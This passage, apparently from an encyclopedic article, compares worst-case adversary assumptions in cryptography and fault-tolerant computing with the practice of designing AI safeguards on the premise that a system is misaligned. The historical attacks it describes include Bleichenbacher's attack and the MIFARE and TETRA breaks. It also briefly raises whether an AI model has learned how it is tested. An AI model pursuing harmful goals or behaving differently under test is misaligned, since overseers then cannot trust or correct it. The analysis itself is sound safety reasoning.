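# Worst-case adversary assumptions in security and fault-tolerance engineering, and whether they justify assuming that an AI system is misaligned

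## What it means to assume an adversary

Under a worst-case adversary assumption, an engineer assumes that a hostile party is present, or that a broken part may behave as harmfully as it can, and designs the system to keep working anyway. The engineer does this regardless of how likely either case is. Cryptographers, builders of fault-tolerant computers and defenders of computer networks each follow some version of this rule. People now also disagree about whether the same reasoning justifies assuming that an AI system has harmful goals.

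An engineer protecting a water pump from lightning, where there is no adversary, starts from a strike rate. In the 2024 edition of its lightning standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) calculates the expected yearly number of dangerous events from the density of points at which lightning hits the ground. If that density is two strike points per square kilometre per year, and the pump house draws strikes from a hundredth of a square kilometre, the engineer expects one strike in fifty years. The previous edition, IEC (2010), described how to use such a figure. The engineer sets an upper limit on the risk they will tolerate, then chooses protection that brings the risk down to that limit. Where lightning rarely strikes, the pump may need no protection.

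An engineer who has to protect a message from a spy assumes that a spy is reading the line, works out what the spy could do with the traffic, and picks a cipher that holds up against it. Nobody publishes figures on how common spies are, and the engineer does not look for any before making this assumption.

*Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)* (Wyss, 2022), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, distinguishes accidents from malevolent acts by the questions an analyst asks about them. The analyst asks how often an accident can occur, but for a malevolent act asks whether someone could cause the event if they wanted to, and whether anyone would want to if they could.

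A saboteur can wreck the pump as thoroughly as lightning can, so nothing about the pump itself makes its failure a matter for statistics. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* criticises the water sector for using risk models based on an adversary's motives and capabilities and on attack probabilities drawn from past frequency or available intelligence. Such models do not adequately assess how a facility would fare in an unexpected attack. Many security analysts nonetheless estimate the likelihood of attack, as Biringer and Danneels do in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, also from Sandia. Assuming an adversary is therefore a choice that some fields have made, and it does not follow automatically from having human enemies.

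### Threat models, bounds and worst cases

A *threat model* states who or what may cause harm, what they can do and what the designer wants to protect. A standard textbook, *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021), adds that the designer should record which threats the design does not address. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment, though a threat model need not include any probabilities.

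A *stipulated adversary* is a hostile party whose presence the designer assumes instead of estimating its probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets one, called the design basis threat, for the plants it licenses. It describes the attributes of adversaries who might attempt radiological sabotage, theft or diversion, and the plant's physical protection must defend against them "with high assurance". This requirement applies even if nobody has seen such a group near the plant. Biringer and Danneels explain that such a description often runs to several paragraphs and covers how many attackers there are, how they operate, what tools and weapons they carry, and what acts they are willing to commit. In their method, analysts compile it from police and intelligence sources and from past incidents. Evidence about real attackers can thus shape the stipulated adversary, even when the designer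 makes no allowance for the chance that no attacker will come.

The *adversary bound* is the limit placed on a stipulated adversary. Every stipulated adversary needs one, because no design survives an opponent who can do anything. The sort of defence that makes sense also depends on the bound. Van Oorschot illustrates this by comparing a lone gunman on foot with a battalion of tanks under air cover.

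Cryptography usually limits the adversary's computing power. *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2019) restricts the adversary to computations that finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter *n* (roughly, the length of the key). Legitimate users' computations must stay within a small polynomial that the designer fixes in advance, while the adversary's may use any polynomial, however large. Within that limit, the adversary may succeed only with *negligible* probability, which is one that falls below 1/*p*(*n*) for every positive polynomial *p* once *n* is large enough. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not. Because cryptography assumes an adversary, this probability is the chance that an attack succeeds if the adversary tries it, not the chance that an adversary exists.

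Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate by exchanging messages, usually assume that the adversary controls at most *f* of the *n* participants. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists other limits that a designer has to settle: whether the adversary must pick its victims before the protocol starts or can choose them as it learns, whether it can read messages between honest participants, and whether it can abandon one victim and take over another. Two designs said to withstand *f* corrupted participants may differ a great deal on these points.

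The *worst case* is the most damaging behaviour possible within the limits a threat model sets. If the model allows the adversary to control three servers out of ten, the worst case is those three sending coordinated false messages at the most damaging moment. Losing all ten would be worse, but the model excludes it, so a proof of security under that model does not apply if it happens.

### Three conventions

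Kerckhoffs's principle requires a cipher to stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers may keep the method secret but must not rely on that secrecy.

A component with a *crash fault* stops and does nothing more, whereas a component with a *Byzantine fault* may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different observers. *Byzantine fault tolerance* is the ability of a group of components to keep working correctly when a bounded number of them have Byzantine faults. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's paper. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes the components as generals, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a battle plan by messenger.

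*Assume breach* means designing a network as if an intruder were already inside it. *Zero trust* architecture puts this into practice by checking every request, regardless of where it comes from. A request from a desk in the head office gets the same scrutiny as one from abroad.

### Existence, capability and strategy

Assuming an adversary can mean three things. A designer can assume that an adversary exists, that it has particular knowledge and capabilities, or that it will choose the most damaging move open to it. People tend to call all three "worst case" without distinguishing them, and applied researchers often leave them vague. The key recommendation of *The Role of the Adversary Model in Applied Security Research* (Do, Martini and Choo, 2018) is that authors clearly define the adversary's goals, assumptions and capabilities.

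The three do not always occur together. Abraham describes a *passive* adversary, which sees everything that the participants it controls can see but follows the protocol exactly, so it exists and learns but never makes a damaging move. He also mentions *covert* adversaries, which can misbehave but may hold back for fear of being caught and punished. In that case the designer assumes that the adversary is able to misbehave, but not that it always will. Van Oorschot notes that in ordinary security practice, too, an adversary and a weakness it could exploit may both be present without an attack following, because the adversary is indifferent or has too little to gain.

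Biringer and Danneels make a similar separation in their procedure for rating the likelihood of attack. The analyst asks in turn whether a threat is present, whether it has the resources to do the harm, whether it has shown the intention or has a history of such acts, and whether it has targeted the facility in question. If the threat is not present, the rating is very low, and each further "yes" raises it. Someone who stipulates an adversary assumes the answer to one or more of these questions instead of investigating it, and it matters which questions they treat this way.

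The assumption about strategy is that the adversary may use any strategy within the bound. Goldreich argues that it makes little sense to assume anything more specific, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for attacks that the designer did not foresee. This assumption is the easiest to misread, because it sounds like a prediction that the adversary will be brilliant. The designer doesn't need to predict how the adversary thinks, since a design that holds against every strategy within the bound also holds against the worst one. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), written for people who write web standards, advises that an adversary has specific goals and motivations, which one must understand to model it correctly. This is compatible with Goldreich's position, because a designer can use the adversary's goals to decide what needs protecting without knowing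 which route the adversary will take.

Measured against this division, the three conventions assume rather different things.

Kerckhoffs's principle is an assumption about what an enemy knows. It presupposes an enemy, since people encrypt messages only when someone else might want to read them, but it gives no reason to believe that one exists and does not specify what the enemy will do. Cryptographers later added modern definitions of security, which require a cipher to withstand every feasible strategy.

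Byzantine fault tolerance makes its strongest assumption about how faulty components behave. They may do anything, so the designer must plan for the worst they could do. It assumes much less about whether any faulty components exist than the talk of traitors suggests. The designer allows for *up to* a certain number of them, and the system must also work if there are none. The faults need not be malicious either. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, analyses processors that send inconsistent information to the others, which a defective circuit can do as well as a saboteur can.

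"Assume breach" is the only convention whose central claim is that an adversary exists and is already in the network. It also implies a little capability, because the intruder has at least a foothold inside the outer defences. How much further the intruder can reach depends on the rest of the threat model, and the phrase doesn't specify how skilfully the intruder will use the position.

### Assuming that an AI system is misaligned

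A *misaligned AI system* is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. The dispute concerns the narrower case in which those goals lead the system to cause serious harm.

A risk equation shows what it would mean to assume this. Biringer and Danneels write risk as

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

where P_A is the likelihood of an attack, P_E the probability that the security system stops it, and C the loss if it succeeds. For an AI system, P_A divides naturally into two factors: the probability that the system has harmful goals, and the probability that it acts on them if it has them. An analyst who assumes misalignment sets the first factor to one and asks what follows.

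An analyst who assumes an adversary may not dismiss a risk by arguing that the threat is absent. Van Oorschot gives the example of an asset worth $100 million that a lava flow would certainly damage. With no volcano nearby, the probability of the threat is zero and so is the risk, regardless of the asset's value or vulnerability. Assuming that an AI system is misaligned rules out the equivalent argument, that there is no risk because the system is aligned.

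Setting the probability of harmful goals to one settles only that an adversary exists. The analyst still has to say what the system knows, what it can do, and whether it will pick the most damaging action available, and the answers can change the result of the equation by orders of magnitude. A system with harmful goals might be too weak to do much damage, know too little about the safeguards around it to get past them, or fail to notice its best opportunity.

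Suppose that the chance of an AI system having harmful goals is one in a hundred, that a system with such goals would certainly act on them once, that the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, and that a successful attempt costs $100 million. The expected loss is then $100,000. Assuming an adversary means setting the probability of harmful goals to one, which raises the expected loss to $10 million. The larger figure is the expected loss *if* the system has harmful goals, rather than a forecast, so an analyst can report it while believing that the system very probably has none.

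For some decisions, it is enough to know the conditional figure, which is the expected loss if the AI system has harmful goals. If safeguards that stop ninety attempts in a hundred are replaced with ones that stop ninety-nine, the expected loss falls to a tenth of what it was, whether or not the calculation includes the probability of harmful goals. That probability cancels out of the comparison, provided that the choice of safeguard does not change it. The probability does matter when the analyst asks whether the better safeguards are worth their price, or whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

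Some AI safety researchers design safeguards on the premise that the system they are guarding against has harmful goals. Security and fault-tolerance engineering make similar worst-case assumptions, but they provide a precedent for this practice only to the extent that their reasons also apply to AI. For example, a rule requiring lightning rods on church steeples is a precedent for requiring them on radio masts, which are also tall, but not in cellars. If the reasons don't apply to AI, the practice may still be sound, but its defenders will have to argue for it on other grounds.

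The test applies separately to assumptions about an adversary's existence, capability and strategy, because a field may have excellent reasons for one of these assumptions and never have needed any for another. For example, a reason to assume that an enemy would know the cipher gives no grounds for thinking that an enemy exists.

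## Kerckhoffs's principle: the enemy knows the system

In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born teacher of German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The article set out six requirements that a cipher should meet before an army relies on it. The second is now called Kerckhoffs's principle.

Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, explains the article as a response to the telegraph. Since the Renaissance, messengers had carried enciphered dispatches by hand. Once officers at several levels of command were sending messages over the same wires, an army had to protect a whole system of communication. Kerckhoffs accordingly separated two cases. A few people exchanging letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious scheme. The commanders of an army need a method that will serve indefinitely, they cannot change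 their arrangements whenever they like, and they must carry nothing that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch. For them he required the following:

1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not depend on secrecy, and it must do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it.
3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they wish.
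4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. One person must be able to carry and operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

### Moving the secret into the key

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" in the second requirement to mean the secrecy of the system's physical parts: its tables, codebooks and machines. The key remains secret. His main target was the French army's codebook at the time, in which numbers stood for syllables, words or whole phrases. An army that gives such a book to many officers puts it at risk whenever one of them fights. Kerckhoffs remarked that one could see this without suspecting clerks of corruption. Protecting the book also tended to restrict enciphered messages to commanders-in-chief, while Kerckhoffs and several generals wanted them used much more widely.

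The more copies there are, the more likely the enemy is to capture one. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of falling into enemy hands during a campaign. The enemy then has about a 5% chance of getting at least one copy if there are five, and about an 87% chance if there are two hundred. Kerckhoffs gave no such calculation, but his argument depends on likelihood. He expected the enemy to learn the method because many people would carry it into many battles.

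Kerckhoffs's remedy was to put all the secrecy into the key. In one of his examples, the key is the word *Champigny*. The sender numbers its letters by their alphabetical order, which gives 241685379, and uses that number to rearrange the alphabet. An enemy who captures the instructions still lacks the word, and the correspondents can agree on a new word far more quickly than an army can compile, print and deliver a new codebook. Guillot states the general rule as keeping secret whatever would be easiest to change if it leaked.

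A cipher can keep its secret in the key and still be weak. The *Champigny* cipher always turns the same letter into the same symbol, so a codebreaker can guess that the most frequent symbol stands for E and work out the rest. Kerckhoffs therefore also needed his first requirement, that the system be indecipherable in practice.

Kerckhoffs wrote that the ability to change keys was essential, but that it was a deceptive advantage, which nobody should count on amid the accidents of a long campaign. Some officers held that a cipher need last only three or four hours, since orders soon lose their value. Kerckhoffs replied that the commander of a besieged town may need his message to the relieving army to stay secret for more than a day. An enemy who works out the key from one dispatch can also read every other dispatch in that key. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and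 Akhawe think that people who cite the principle often forget the requirement to be able to replace the key. Even with an excellent, public cipher, if a manufacturer builds the same permanent key into every unit of a product, anyone who extracts it from one unit has the key to all the others, and their owners cannot change it.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, says that designers should *consider* everything but the key public knowledge, which does not oblige anyone to publish a cipher. Kerckhoffs himself sometimes went further. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, and he expected officers who had learned codebreaking to avoid the blunders that give keys away. Yet Guillot points out that, at the end of the second part of his article, Kerckhoffs announces that a new cipher meets all his requirements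 and then says that propriety prevents him from describing it.

### Shannon's reasons

The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the principle into a mathematical theory of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, with a probability attached to each key. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which key the correspondents picked. Cryptographers call this assumption Shannon's maxim and usually shorten it to "the enemy knows the system".

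Shannon first justifies the assumption by convenience, since it makes the problem mathematically tractable. Without it, a theorist would have to specify what the enemy knows about the method, and the results would hold only for an enemy with exactly that knowledge. Shannon then considers the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face.

Part of his answer is that the theory can treat uncertainty about the method as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three kinds of cipher the sender used, we can describe all three as a single larger cipher in which the first part of the key selects the kind. This means that keeping the method secret may add little security. If the three kinds are equally likely, concealing the choice adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the key. A secret choice among a thousand equally likely designs adds about ten bits, and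 the designer could get the same increase by adding ten binary digits to the key.

This treatment does not cover an entirely new system, because an enemy who has never thought of it cannot assign it a probability. For such a system, Shannon instead argues that assuming that the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe", but also realistic in the long run, since one must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

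These two claims need different support. The claim about safety follows from logic, because a cipher that withstands an enemy who knows the method also withstands one who does not. It would remain true even if hardly any enemies ever learned the method. The claim about realism is a forecast that experience could refute. If secret ciphers generally stayed secret for as long as anyone cared about the messages, safety would be Shannon's only remaining reason for assuming that the enemy knows the system, and a designer would have to ask what they were giving up to get that safety.

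Shannon also compares the assumption to one in game theory, that the opponent will find out a player's strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each throw at random, with equal odds, is no worse off if the opponent learns those odds, as long as the opponent cannot see the next throw. The odds correspond to the cipher system and the throw to the key. Shannon writes that in both settings the assumption clearly defines what the opponent knows.

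### The adversary as an algorithm

Shannon proved that a cipher can meet Kerckhoffs's second requirement and still be mathematically unbreakable, which Kerckhoffs had thought impossible. A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if intercepting a message doesn't change the enemy's probabilities for what it says, so even an enemy with unlimited time and manpower learns nothing from it. Shannon also showed that this requires as many possible keys as possible messages, so people who keep writing to each other must keep supplying fresh key at least as fast as they produce text.

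If the key is short, a small amount of intercepted text is enough to determine the message. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon nonetheless estimates that about thirty letters of English are enough to leave only one sensible solution. Beyond that length, only the work of finding that solution protects the message. For this reason, modern cryptographers usually assume that the adversary is limited to polynomial-time computation, as Goldreich does, and accept a negligible chance that the adversary will succeed.

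They express the rest of the threat model as a game between the adversary, which is an algorithm, and a *challenger*, which operates the cipher. Take public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The encrypted text is the *ciphertext*. The chosen-ciphertext game runs as follows:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one. The adversary also has a full description of the encryption and decryption algorithms.
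2. The adversary submits any ciphertexts it likes, and the challenger decrypts them.
3. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose *b*, which is 0 or 1, and returns an encryption *c*\* of *m*_b.
4. The adversary may ask for further decryptions, of anything except *c*\* itself.
5. The adversary guesses the value of *b*.

An adversary that ignores everything and guesses at random is right half the time. Its *advantage* measures how much better than that it does:

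Adv = | Pr[the guess equals *b*] − 1/2 |

A cipher is secure under chosen-ciphertext attack if every polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible advantage, which is the difference between its probability of guessing correctly and 1/2. (Some textbooks double this figure so that it runs from 0 to 1.) An adversary that was right 51% of the time would have an advantage of 0.01. If it kept that advantage however long the keys became, the cipher would fail the definition.

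The standard is strict in two respects. First, the adversary chooses both messages, so it knows everything about the text except which of the two was encrypted, and it wins if it can extract that single bit. Second, the definition fixes the cipher before it refers to "every" adversary, so it follows Kerckhoffs's principle by including adversaries tailored to that cipher with full knowledge of its design.

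Few practical ciphers have been unconditionally proven to meet the standard. Cryptographers typically show instead that any adversary with more than a negligible advantage could be used to quickly solve a problem they believe is hard, such as factoring a very large number. The bound on the adversary's advantage therefore depends partly on an unproven mathematical assumption.

RSA, a public-key cipher from the 1970s, fails the game in its plain form. The public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, and the sender encrypts a message *m* by computing *m*^*e* and keeping the remainder after division by *n*. The private key *d* reverses this. With *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, the message 4 becomes 64, which leaves the ciphertext 31. An adversary may not ask for the decryption of 31, but it can multiply 31 by 2³ to get 248, which leaves 17, and ask for the decryption of 17, which looks unrelated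 to 31. The answer is 8, and the adversary halves it to get the original message, 4.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) that an attacker needs much less than a decryption service to carry out a chosen-ciphertext attack. He noted that people often considered weakness to such attacks merely theoretical. Letting the adversary order decryptions seems excessive, because no sensible organisation decrypts messages for an enemy on request. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* (2000) describes the same general attitude to adversaries that do more than listen.

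His target was PKCS #1, a widely used standard for packing data into a block before RSA encryption. A valid block begins with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte, and then the data. SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing connections between browsers and web servers, used this format when the browser sent the server a secret at the start of a session. If the decrypted block had the wrong format, the server returned an error message. Anyone could therefore send a server a ciphertext and learn one bit about its contents, namely whether the decrypted block had the right format.

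The attack turns that bit into a complete decryption:

- The attacker records a ciphertext *c* and wants the message *m* inside it. As in the example with small numbers, the attacker picks a multiplier *s* and sends the server *c* × *s*^*e*, reduced to its remainder on division by *n*. This decrypts to *m* × *s*, reduced in the same way.
- If the server accepts the format, the attacker knows the first two bytes of that product. The product must lie between 2*B* and 3*B*, where *B* = 2^(8(*k*−2)) and *k* is the length of *n* in bytes.
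- Only certain values of *m* are consistent with this, so the attacker discards the others and chooses a new *s*. Once a single range of candidates remains, the attacker can choose multipliers so that each success roughly halves it. The process ends when only one value is left.

The early search takes most of the attempts. A random number starts with the right two bytes about once in 65,536 tries, and the remaining bytes then fit the format at least 18% of the time, so roughly one attempt in 364,000 succeeds. Bleichenbacher assumes about three such successes are needed, which takes about 1.1 million attempts. Narrowing the range afterwards takes about 11,000 more for a 1,024-bit key. In his experiments, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million ciphertexts.

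Bleichenbacher ran those experiments against his own simulation of a server. A colleague, Hal Finney, checked how three real SSL servers handled errors. One checked only the format. Another checked more but sent different alerts for different faults, which still gave an attacker the necessary information. The third revealed no such information. Bleichenbacher recommended checking a message's integrity immediately after decryption and moving to encryption that withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks. Version 2 of the standard adopted such encryption, and *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* reports that users who stayed with the older version received patches.

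In 1997, a designer would have had good reason to put the chance of an attacker getting the use of a decryption machine near zero. That estimate would not have covered the error message, because nobody had yet thought of it as a decryption machine. A cipher that met the chosen-ciphertext definition was safe anyway, since an adversary that can obtain full decryptions can do anything that an adversary with one bit can do. The case is good evidence for assuming that an adversary has more capability than anyone has seen an attacker use. But it is a single case, which people remember because the assumption proved useful, and it does not show how often such assumptions lead designers to protect against attacks that never come.

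### Two secret ciphers

Shannon's prediction that enemies eventually learn how a system works has had some clear tests, because a few manufacturers kept selling products with secret ciphers long after academic cryptographers had stopped recommending such ciphers.

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card chip from the Dutch company NXP, used in transport tickets and employee door passes. Its secret cipher, CRYPTO1, had a 48-bit key. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl, Evans, Starbug and Plötz reconstructed the circuit by grinding the chip down and photographing each layer under a microscope. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, published the same year by Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University in Nijmegen, describes how to recover a secret key from one or two authentication attempts with a genuine card reader, in less than a second on ordinary hardware. The key was short,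 but this attack was far faster than trying all 2⁴⁸ keys because the cipher's structure revealed much of the key. Someone with the key could clone a card or restore it to an earlier state, with its old balance. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the Nijmegen group from publishing, and the court refused.

TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, armed forces, emergency services and operators of pipelines, railways and power grids use around the world. In the 1990s its designers produced four secret encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, for different classes of customer. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) gave the specifications only to approved parties who signed a non-disclosure agreement, and required manufacturers to protect their products against reverse engineering. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, recovered three of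 the four algorithms from an ordinary Motorola radio. They exploited a software flaw to run their own code on the radio's main processor, used that to take over a second processor, and then measured small differences in how long the protected part of the chip took to decrypt data. From these timings they worked out the key that protected the ciphers.

All four ciphers nominally have 80-bit keys, but TEA1 first compresses its key to 32 bits. According to code published by Crypto Museum, it feeds the key's ten bytes one at a time into a register that holds only four. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and the researchers could find the right one in less than a minute on a standard laptop. At the same speed, searching all 80-bit keys would take more than 500 million years. Meijer and colleagues found no comparable weakness in TEA2 or TEA3. All three ciphers lost their secrecy, but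 only TEA1 had violated Kerckhoffs's principle by depending on that secrecy for its security.

In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the responsible committee, defended obscurity as "also a way of maintaining security". He said he knew of no attacks on TETRA, and the interviewer replied that an intelligence agency exploiting the weakness would not announce it. Murgatroyd also said that export rules had forced the designers to weaken TEA1, and that 32 bits had probably been enough at the time. Crypto Museum reports that the researchers responded to the claim about 32 bits by running their cracking tool on a laptop from 1998.

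The secrecy also prevented customers, such as a pipeline company, from learning that their radios' 80-bit key was in effect far shorter. Murgatroyd agreed that this made it hard for them to judge whether the product was secure enough for their needs. Even the ETSI group that commissioned the ciphers did not know about the shortened key until the designers delivered the ciphers.

One flaw in TETRA shows that publishing a specification does not ensure effective scrutiny. TETRA encrypts a message by combining it with a *keystream*, a sequence of bits that the radio derives from the key and the current time. Base stations broadcast the time without any protection, so an attacker posing as a base station can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old keystream for a new message. Anything the attacker can guess about the new message then reveals the corresponding part of the old one. This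 works whichever cipher the radio uses, and the rules that allow it were always in the public part of the standard. Murgatroyd pointed out that every flaw except the one in TEA1 was in the open protocol, not in the secret algorithms. Meijer and colleagues agree that researchers could have found this one without the secret ciphers, and speculate that the closed character of TETRA security discouraged them from looking. That may be right, but the specification was still public for more than two decades without effective scrutiny.

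ETSI first responded with new algorithms, TEA5 to TEA7, and kept those secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. In November 2023, however, it announced that it would publish the algorithms, and acknowledged that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used (ETSI, 2023). Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports that the decision covered all seven. A year later, Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) presented the first thorough public analysis of TEA3. They describe TEA1, TEA4 and the replacement TEA7 as obviously weakened.

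### When secrecy helps

*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, argues that under certain conditions openness and secrecy help attackers and defenders equally. It disputes the idea, which a list of broken secret ciphers can suggest, that openness always favours the defender. In large programs with many flaws, engineers observe that after *t* hours of testing, the remaining flaws come to light at a rate of about *K*/*t* per hour, where *K* is a constant. Suppose that hiding the design makes flaws λ times harder for everybody to find. Then *t* hours of testing find only as many flaws as *t*/λ hours would with an open design, so an attacker unhindered by the secrecy would find the remaining flaws at a rate of *K*/(*t*/λ), or λ*K*/*t*. But hiding the design also slows attackers by a factor of λ, which brings the rate back to *K*/*t*,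 the same as with an open design.

Anderson offered the result as a baseline for identifying what upsets the balance in a particular case. In TETRA's case, non-disclosure agreements probably favoured the attackers. Meijer and colleagues argue that the restrictions hindered academics, who obey the law and want to publish, much more than they would hinder a malicious actor. Secrecy can also favour the defenders. If a manufacturer's own engineers test thoroughly with the full design, withholding it from outsiders slows the attackers more than the testers.

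Kerckhoffs's principle holds even where openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Anderson's calculation is about how quickly people find accidental flaws, but the weakness in TEA1 was deliberate. Anyone who read the algorithm could see it, so the cipher had little protection except its secrecy.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire asks why soldiers and cryptographers hold opposite views of secrecy. He classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Soldiers have good reason to keep a convoy's route secret, because publishing it would help attackers a great deal and defenders little. Publishing a cipher lets experts find its faults and tells attackers little that they could not work out for themselves.

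He explains the difference largely by how many attempts an attacker gets. A hidden defence works best against the first attack, when the attacker does not know it is there. It helps much less if the attacker can easily try again many times, learn something each time and tell others. Ciphers, mass-market software and firewalls all allow this. Bleichenbacher's attack used about a million failed attempts, each of which took little effort and revealed a little information. The TETRA researchers averaged thousands of timings on a radio in their own possession, where no network operator could notice them.

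Swire's model does not specify how many attempts it takes before secrecy stops being worthwhile, and people can disagree about how to classify a system. Governments treated the TETRA ciphers as a matter of national security, like the convoy's route, although they were in millions of radios that anyone could buy. Kerckhoffs's reasons for assuming that the enemy knows the system depended on there being many copies, a long campaign and a secret that the army could not replace quickly. A commander who sets one ambush and tells only the soldiers who will carry it out has none of those reasons to plan as though the enemy already knew. These conditions also matter for newer questions, such as whether an AI model has learned how it is tested.

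## Byzantine fault tolerance: a broken component may do anything

The engineers who first designed for Byzantine faults were worried about broken hardware in aircraft, rather than the enemy reading messages that Kerckhoffs and Shannon had planned for. By the early 1970s it was clear that computers would soon help to fly airliners. In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer dependable enough to control an aircraft's safety-critical functions, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. SRI called its design SIFT, for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance.

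### The SIFT flight computer

Airliners already carried computers for navigation and stability. According to *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978), if one failed, the crew could take over its function or do without it. But NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, and these would need constant corrections from a computer to fly safely. The University of Pisa's *SIFT Study* (2017) gives the usual requirement as a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a computer running continuously would fail about once in 114,000 years.

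Wensley and colleagues estimated from parts counts and typical reliability figures that each of SIFT's main processors would fail about once in 10,000 hours, 100,000 times too often. They therefore had several processors run each critical task. Each processor stores its result in its own memory, which the others can read but cannot overwrite. A processor that needs the result reads all the copies and takes the majority value, typically two out of three. If a processor makes repeated errors, the system moves its tasks to other processors.

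Earlier researchers had mostly studied simple faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1. Wensley and colleagues thought this approach no longer suited modern chips, whose complex faults could affect a whole unit in subtle ways. Their design classifies each unit as failed or working and assumes nothing about how a failed unit behaves.

The design tolerated differences of up to 50 microseconds between its processors' clocks, so the clocks had to correct one another regularly. In the traditional method, each of at least three clocks compares itself with the others and moves to the median value. If one clock is faulty, the median is either a good clock's value or between two good values. Concluding from this that the method is safe assumes that every observer gets the same reading from the faulty clock.

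Suppose clock A is 20 microseconds ahead of clock B, and clock C is faulty. A reads C as 30 microseconds ahead of B, while B reads C as 10 microseconds behind B. Measured from B, A's three values are 30, 20 and 0, and the median is A's own. B's three values are 20, 0 and −10, and the median is B's own. Neither clock adjusts its time, so the two good clocks keep drifting apart until the system fails. A degraded pulse from C could cause the conflicting readings, because two detectors may register it at different times.

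Nobody knew how likely a clock was to fail in just this way, and testing cannot measure rates this small. Wensley and colleagues therefore decided not to let any condition of unknown probability bring down the system, however implausible it seemed. The clocks had to stay synchronised even if the failing part's behaviour looked "unrealistically malicious". The designers could exclude a behaviour only by proving that it was sufficiently improbable. They used statistics to estimate how often processors fail, but assumed the worst case for what a failed processor does.

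A small repair to the median method would not have helped, because three clocks cannot reliably synchronise if one of them may behave arbitrarily. The SIFT team proved this and devised a method that works with four. In a note on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport writes that people working on SIFT had formulated the general problem before he arrived at SRI.

### Two conditions for agreement

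Lamport and colleagues restated the problem in 1982 as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. Each general forms an opinion on whether to attack or retreat, and they want to combine these opinions by majority vote. For this to work, all the loyal generals must count the same votes, but a traitor can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". The problem therefore comes down to how one general can reliably send one value to all the others. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and the procedure has to guarantee two things:

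1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

In a flight computer, the commander is whatever supplies an input, such as a sensor, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it. "Loyal" means working correctly.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Lieutenants can satisfy the first by always retreating, and the second by doing whatever the commander tells them. Meeting both is hard when the traitor may be the commander or any of the lieutenants.

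### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Lamport and colleagues first consider *oral* messages, whose content the sender controls completely. Ordinary messages between computers are of this kind. With three generals and one traitor, three cases are enough to show the problem:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. By the second condition, Lieutenant 1 must attack.
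2. The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is loyal, truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat.
3. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to retreat. Lieutenant 1 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to attack. By the second condition, Lieutenant 2 must retreat.

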